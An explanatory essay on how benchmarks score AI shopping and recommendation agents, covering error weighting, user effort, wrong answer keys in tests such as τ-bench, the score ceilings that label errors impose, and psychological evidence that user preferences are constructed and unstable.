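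A benchmark has no single user whose weights it could adopt, but it can report the count of each kind of error and let readers apply their own. It could also set a limit, such as one wrong purchase in 50 conversations, and rank the agents within that limit by how few acceptable offers they miss. Choosing the limit still takes judgment, but Ruth may find it easier to understand than a ratio of weights.

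### Counting the user's effort

Long conversations take up the user's time, which is a burden in addition to any mistakes. *Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems* (Bernard and Balog, 2025) defines utility as the user's reward divided by the user's cost. In the simplest version, the reward is the number of recommendations the user accepts and the cost is the number of turns in the conversation.

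They tested this on 467 conversations between people and nine film recommenders, comparing each measure's ranking of the recommenders with a ranking by user satisfaction. Accepted recommendations per turn had a Kendall's τ of 0.78, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The plain success rate had a τ of 0.67. Nine recommenders make 36 pairs, so counting turns put two more pairs in the right order, which is weak evidence that it helps. Recall@1, which checks whether the top recommendation matches a film fixed in advance, had a τ of only 0.07, which is strong evidence against relying on it.

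This ratio has a serious flaw as a measure of purchases because it rewards any acceptance. An agent that buys the Cedar after two turns scores 1/2, and one that buys the Birch after six turns scores 1/6. A correct rejection scores zero no matter how quickly the agent makes it.

Adding effort to the cost of the errors avoids this:

$$
\text{total cost} = c_F \times \text{false acceptances} + c_M \times \text{missed acceptances} + c_T \times \text{turns}
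$$

Here $c_T$ is the penalty for one turn. At four to one, the cautious agent's total error penalty over 100 conversations is 60 lower than the bold agent's. If the penalty for each turn is a tenth of that for a missed acceptance, the cautious agent could take up to six more turns per conversation than the bold agent before losing that advantage.

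## Whether a user has a fixed set of acceptable options

Every score so far depends on someone correctly sorting the options into acceptable and unacceptable. If the Cedar is labelled unacceptable but Ruth would be happy to carry it, an agent that buys it has done well and still gets a zero, however errors are weighted. The people who made the list may have mislabelled some items, which more care would fix. Ruth may also have no settled view for them to record, which is a harder problem.

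### Two purchases that may have been right

Pruksachatkun and colleagues print several transcripts as examples of failure, and at least two of them are doubtful. In one, the ChatGPT shopper bought sweatpants made of a viscose blend with 27% nylon and 5% spandex. According to the caption, the shopper failed because it ignored the fabric notes in its prompt, but those notes link nylon and spandex to moisture-wicking. The notes also include a warning not to "hallucinate" that a product is moisture-wicking, but nothing about viscose or how much nylon is enough, so two careful readers could disagree about whether the sweatpants qualify.

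In the other, a shopper running on Claude Opus 4.8 bought a $15.99 dress partly because it was machine-washable. The shopper had good reason to believe this, because the salesperson's first description of the dress included "machine wash cold", and its later warning covered only the fabric, which could vary by color. The transcript therefore doesn't support the caption's claim that the salesperson had already said the catalogue confirmed neither the fabric nor the care instructions.

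The zero could still be correct. The dress may have failed some other requirement, such as keeping its shape, or the salesperson, which is also a language model, may have made up the washing instructions. In the second case, Decision Alignment (DA) penalized the shopper for the salesperson's mistake. This can happen because DA checks a purchase against a list based on the catalogue, which the shopper knows only through the salesperson.

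Two doubtful examples don't give an error rate, especially since the researchers picked them to illustrate failures. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected version of a test about long documents, has the same limitation on a larger scale. Its corrections come from questions that one system had answered confidently and scored zero on, so the error rate for the whole test is still unknown. Checking only failures also misses choices that were wrongly passed. If Ruth's list includes a laptop she would refuse, an agent that buys it passes, and nobody has a reason to check. An audit of randomly chosen verdicts would find both kinds of error.

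### Wrong answers in τ-bench

Researchers have examined the answer keys of τ-bench, the customer-service test, much more thoroughly. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed every airline and retail task by hand and estimated that errors had limited scores to roughly 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the retail tasks. One retail answer had the agent exchange a product for the identical product, which the shop's rules forbid. One airline answer had the agent send a $150 certificate for a delayed flight, although the rules allow this only when the customer changes or cancels the booking, and this customer had done neither.

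Other tasks left the agent to guess. A customer might ask to pay with "the credit card" while having two on file, and the test accepted only one of them. The researchers found instructions that lacked this sort of detail in 31 of the 50 airline tasks and 53 of the 115 retail tasks. They then corrected the answers, filled in the instructions and ran three models on both versions:

| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
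|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

On the airline tasks, GPT-5 went from 4 points behind Qwen3 to 20 points ahead. The clearer instructions must explain some of the improvement, so wrong answers don't account for all of it. Still, anyone who chose between the two models based on the original scores could easily have picked the weaker one.

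Corrections can lower scores too. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) corrected part of a popular test and reran 16 agents that turn questions into database queries. One agent's accuracy rose from 62% to 81%, another's fell from 56% to 52%, and the rankings changed. For the average agent, the corrections turned about 16 failures into passes and 8 passes into failures, so about a third of the changed results had been undeserved passes. In *Messier*, replacing strict credit with partial credit barely changed the order of agents, so a ranking may depend more on whether the test's answers are correct than on how the test awards credit.

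Sierra published a note on its own airline and retail fixes in February 2026 and released the corrected version, τ³-bench, in March. In the announcement, the company names Amazon's audit as a main source of the fixes, which correct wrong expected actions and resolve ambiguities. Sierra reports that leading models now routinely pass more than 80% of the airline, retail and telecoms tasks. Amazon estimates that a perfect agent would have passed only about 70% of the old airline tasks.

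Newer tasks also contain errors. *SENTINEL* (2026), which presents a method for training customer-service agents, checked 2,572 failed attempts at the banking tasks that Sierra added in τ-Knowledge. It found tasks that no correct agent could pass, because the expected answer contradicted the bank's policy or depended on something that neither the policy nor the customer's instructions settled.

A good agent can still pass a faulty task. If it has to guess between two credit cards, for example, it will sometimes guess the one in the answer key. Princeton's cleaned airline set keeps 26 of the 50 tasks. On Princeton HAL's *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, original)* page, which covers all 50, one agent passed 58.8%, or about 29 tasks. Even if it passed all 26 sound tasks, it must also have passed about three faulty ones.

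### What wrong labels cost a perfect shopper

Suppose a perfect shopper buys a suitable product whenever the salesperson offers one and otherwise leaves. It loses the point if it buys a product that the list wrongly leaves out, or if it leaves after turning down any product that the list wrongly includes.

Let *p* be the share of conversations in which something truly suitable is on offer, and *n* the number of products on offer. Let *u* be the share of suitable products that are missing from the list, and *v* the share of unsuitable products that are on it. If the errors are independent, the perfect shopper's expected score is:

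$$
\text{ceiling} = p\,(1-u) + (1-p)\,(1-v)^n
$$

A CustomerSim search returns four products. If half the conversations include something suitable and both kinds of error are equally common, the ceilings are:

| Wrong labels | Score when it buys | Score when it leaves | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.975 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.882 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.778 |
| 12.5% | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.731 |

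Label errors affect refusals most, because one wrong label among the four products is enough to turn a correct refusal into a missed acceptance. If one label in eight were wrong, a perfect shopper would score 0.731, the same as ChatGPT-5.6. There is no evidence that CustomerSim's labels are wrong nearly that often, but the paper doesn't report an error rate, so it is hard to say how much of the gap between 0.731 and 1 comes from the model's mistakes.

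The ceiling is probably higher in practice. Most unsuitable products fail for an obvious reason, such as price, so *v* is likely to be smaller than *u*. Errors may also cluster, because misreading one shopper's requirement affects several products but only that shopper's conversations.

Wrong labels also make good and bad agents look more alike. If they reverse 12% of verdicts whatever the agent does, an agent that is right 90% of the time scores 80%, and one that is right 70% of the time scores 65%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 15. Repeating each task won't help, because the same labels will be wrong each time.

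### A reliable judge and an odd requirement

Du and colleagues tried to keep errors out of EComAgentBench by using code to set each task's requirements from a real product's catalogue entry before a language model wrote the shopper's request. An agent passes if it recommends that product or another that Gemini 3.1 Pro judges to meet every requirement.

The original product meets the requirements by construction, so the judge is wrong whenever it rejects that product. This happened four times in total, and at most once for any of the seven models. The researchers also checked whether the judge wrongly accepted products. They reviewed by hand all 161 requirements in the 17 GPT-5.4 passes that depended on the judge's decision, and found no errors.

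Seventeen cases is a small sample, and a judge that was wrong up to about 16% of the time could plausibly have produced the same result. But only 83 of the 1,838 passes across all the models relied on the judge, so even if it had been wrong about every one, average accuracy would fall by less than two points. The audit didn't cover alternative products that the judge rejected, some of which may have met every requirement.

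A reliable judge can also enforce a requirement that no shopper would have. In the wireless charger task, the shopper asks for a charger that works with the "2-COIN" operating system. "2-COIN" is a catalogue error, which the researchers kept word for word so that the requirement could still be checked against the catalogue. They discarded 259 of 921 candidate tasks before release, 79 of them because the requirements and the catalogue disagreed. The charger task remained because its requirement, though meaningless, matches the catalogue.

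### Choosing one bet and paying more for the other

Careful labelling helps only if people have settled preferences to record, and psychologists have long had reasons to doubt that they do. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, showed people pairs of bets, one with a better chance of winning and the other with a bigger prize. Participants chose the bet they preferred from each pair, and later put a price on each bet separately. Those who had chosen the bet with the better chance often put a higher price on the other one.

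Lichtenstein and Slovic explain the reversals by saying that people who price a bet start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, so the prize strongly affects the price. People who choose between two bets have no such starting point. The two researchers first studied students in a laboratory, and later found the same reversals among gamblers playing for real money in a Las Vegas casino.

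Slovic's review *The construction of preference* (1995) describes the view that people often construct their preferences while answering a question about them. He asks in what sense preferences exist if two fair ways of asking about them produce different rankings. Simon and colleagues (2008) cite a large body of research in which people are unsure what they prefer and change their preferences as they decide.

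So if a test designer asks Ruth which laptops she would take, and then asks for the most she would pay for each, the answers may produce two different lists. But a change in how she ranks the laptops doesn't always change which ones she accepts. Ruth could prefer the Alder on Monday and the Birch on Tuesday, and both would still be acceptable. Reversals are a bigger problem for scores that depend on the order, such as strict preference overlap or the share of optimal plans in *COMPASS*. A yes-or-no list is most likely to change for laptops that Ruth would only just accept or only just refuse.

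People also change their answers when the question stays the same. Amatriain and colleagues reported in 2009 that people who rated the same item twice did not always give it the same rating. If Ruth changed her verdict on one laptop in ten between Monday and Tuesday, her Tuesday verdicts would match her Monday list only 90% of the time, and an agent that knew her perfectly could hardly be expected to do better. Like wrong labels, this inconsistency lowers the highest score an agent can be expected to reach, but more careful labelling wouldn't reduce it.

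### Users who have to learn what they want

Some users can't answer a question until somebody explains it. A first-time hiker who has never heard of lug depth, the depth of the tread on a boot's sole, can't say how much of it she wants. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, built a test called CoShop around users like her. *AcCoRD* also has wishes that form during the conversation, but in CoShop most of the user's preferences work this way. The test divides the features of a product into three kinds:

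| Kind of feature | Examples from clothing | What the user needs before forming a preference |
|---|---|---|
| Search | price, size | a question |
| Experience | sequins, a detachable hood | examples to look at |
| Credence | viscose or lyocell fabric | an explanation |

The names come from economics, where they distinguish qualities that a buyer can judge before buying, only after using the product, or hardly ever. CoShop instead uses them to describe what a user needs to form a preference. For a credence feature, one relevant explanation is enough for the user to form one.

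Saracay and colleagues tested the idea on 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater. For each of ten features, the participants could state a preference, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Every participant needed help with at least one feature. In 85% of cases people could state a preference after seeing examples, and in 75% after reading an explanation. The study is small, and its design made help easy to request. It also can't show whether the help uncovered a preference or prompted people to invent one, the possibility Slovic's work raises.

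In the test, a simulated user has a target item in mind but is at first aware of only a few of the features that matter. For clothes, the average is about 4 of 37. Questions can bring out only the search features, which number about 6. Another 21 need examples and 9 need explanations, so an agent that only asks questions will leave most of the user's preferences unformed.

The agent talks with the user for up to five turns, then searches the catalogue and recommends five items. The user picks one based on the features the user has learned to care about, and the attempt succeeds only if that item is the target. None of the five models tested succeeded more than 56% of the time with clothes, films or books. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 94.3% when it received every preference at the start and 27.6% when it had to help the user form them. If the five recommendations always included the target, a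 user picking at random would choose it 20% of the time.

The researchers found two main causes. The agents left out or misdescribed features in their reports, so users couldn't recognize the right item even when it was there. The agents also did too little during the conversation to teach users what to look for.

CoShop does not go as far as Slovic, however. It fixes the target before the conversation begins, and each preference the user forms about a feature is the target's value for it. An explanation can reveal what the user wants but can't change it, and a preference never changes once formed. The user therefore has a fixed answer, though at first neither the user nor the agent knows all of it.

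The test is also much stricter than checking the choice against a list of acceptable items. Only one of the 37,570 products in the clothing catalogue counts as correct, so ending up with a nearly identical sweater counts as a failure. A score of 27.6% therefore doesn't mean that nearly three quarters of users would be unhappy with what they got.

### Which version of the user to score against

If users learn during the conversation, the set of options they accept can change before the agent makes its choice. Suppose Ruth has never carried a laptop to work and hasn't thought about weight. She would accept the Cedar when she starts shopping, but not after an agent explains what it is like to carry 2.2 kg every day. If the agent buys the Cedar without mentioning weight, its choice fits the set she started with but not the one she would have had after the explanation.

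Scoring against the second list would give agents a reason to inform their users, but it would also reward persuasion. A seller who convinces Ruth that $1,100 is a sensible price for a laptop has made the Elm acceptable to her. Persuasion can't change a list made before the conversation, which is a good reason to keep one even if people's preferences do change. A test could also update the list only when the user learns a fact about the product or its use, and ignore changes that follow a sales pitch. Someone would then have to judge what caused each change, which is difficult because good salespeople mix facts with persuasion.

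### Budgets, sizes and allergies

Defenders of fixed lists can reply that most of the constraints these tests check exist before anyone asks about them. A shopper's milk allergy doesn't depend on how a question is phrased, and neither does whether a laptop fits in Ruth's bag. The 1971 reversals involved weighing a chance against a prize, but a shopper can see that a shoe is two sizes too small without making that kind of trade-off.

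This reply is strong for allergies and sizes but weaker for budgets. In the sweater study, gender was the only one of the ten features that all 25 participants handled the same way. Price was another of the ten, so at least one person wanted examples or an explanation before naming a price. People can also raise a budget when they see something better. Ruth's $900 is as firm as a shoe size if it is all the money she has, but if it is her guess at what a decent laptop costs, she may change it after one good explanation.

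A firm requirement can still be hard to check. The allergic shopper knows what she needs, but a catalogue may not record traces of milk. A fixed list of acceptable options works only if the user knows the requirement in advance and the catalogue records whether each product meets it.

### Delegating only what the user can specify

Abdollahpouri and colleagues propose a similar standard for deciding what to hand to an agent in the first place. They rate decisions on how fully the user can specify them in advance, how well a machine can check the result, and how much is at stake:

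| Decision | Can the user specify it? | Can a machine check it? | Stakes | How far to delegate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder the usual printer paper | high | high | low | fully |
| Book a nonstop round trip under $500 | high | high | low | high |
| Pick a family health-insurance plan | medium | medium | high | medium to high |
| Choose a film for tonight | low | low | low | low |
| Choose a dress for a summer wedding | low | low | low | minimal |

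These ratings are the researchers' own judgements, not based on data. They also seem to give stakes the least weight. An agent would get more say over the insurance plan than over tonight's film, even though a bad plan would do far more harm.

By this standard, many of the tests concern decisions that people should mostly make themselves. τ-Rec is entirely about films, and 150 of CustomerSim's 360 shoppers want clothes. τ-Rec avoids the problem by checking only what is recorded in its catalogue, so the user may still dislike a film that passes.

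For most purchases, a user can specify part of what they want. A wedding dress has to fit and be affordable, and an agent can check both. For purchases in the middle of their range, Abdollahpouri and colleagues suggest that the agent discard options that break a fixed limit and let the user choose among the rest. A test of such an agent would need a list only for the fixed limits. But CoShop's users also made the final choice from a shortlist, and they often failed to recognize the item they wanted. An agent that leaves the choice to the user therefore has to explain how the remaining options differ.

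### Making room for disagreement

Test designers can also keep the list and make it less brittle, for example by having several people label each product. If each labeller is wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of three is wrong only 0.7% of the time, which would raise the ceiling in the earlier example from 88% to 98%. This removes slips of attention, but not errors that everyone makes for the same reason, such as misreading an ambiguous fabric note.

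If people still disagree about whether a choice is acceptable, the score can reflect that disagreement. If three out of five people would let the ChatGPT shopper buy its sweatpants, the test could give the purchase 0.6 of a point, or it could accept either decision. Cuadron and colleagues took roughly the second approach in several airline tasks. In one, the original answer allowed only a booking without checked bags, and the corrected version also accepts three, six or nine, since the airline's rules permit them all.

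Labellers could also mark a product "uncertain". Suppose an agent is clearly right in 70 of 100 conversations and clearly wrong in 20, and the other 10 depend on an uncertain label. The test would report a score between 70% and 80%. Leaving out the 10 conversations would give a single score of 78%, but it would probably make the test easier, because the uncertain products are often the near misses that best show whether an agent is attentive. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* keeps the original answers to about 95 questions where a capable system's answer differed from the answer key and the researchers couldn't prove the key wrong. It documents these disputes so that others can see which results depend on those answers.

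The most direct way to check this with real users is to ask them again. Asking Ruth about the same laptops twice before an agent is involved would show how consistent her answers are, and so how high a score an agent could reasonably reach. Asking her again a month after the purchase would show things that no list could contain, such as whether 1.4 kg still feels light after a week of carrying it. A payment record wouldn't show whether she was glad she bought the laptop.

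The second check is slow and expensive, and Ruth's answer may reflect a late delivery or a change of job as much as the agent's choice. It also covers only what the agent bought. If the agent wrongly turned down the Birch, Ruth won't have used it and can't report that it would have suited her.
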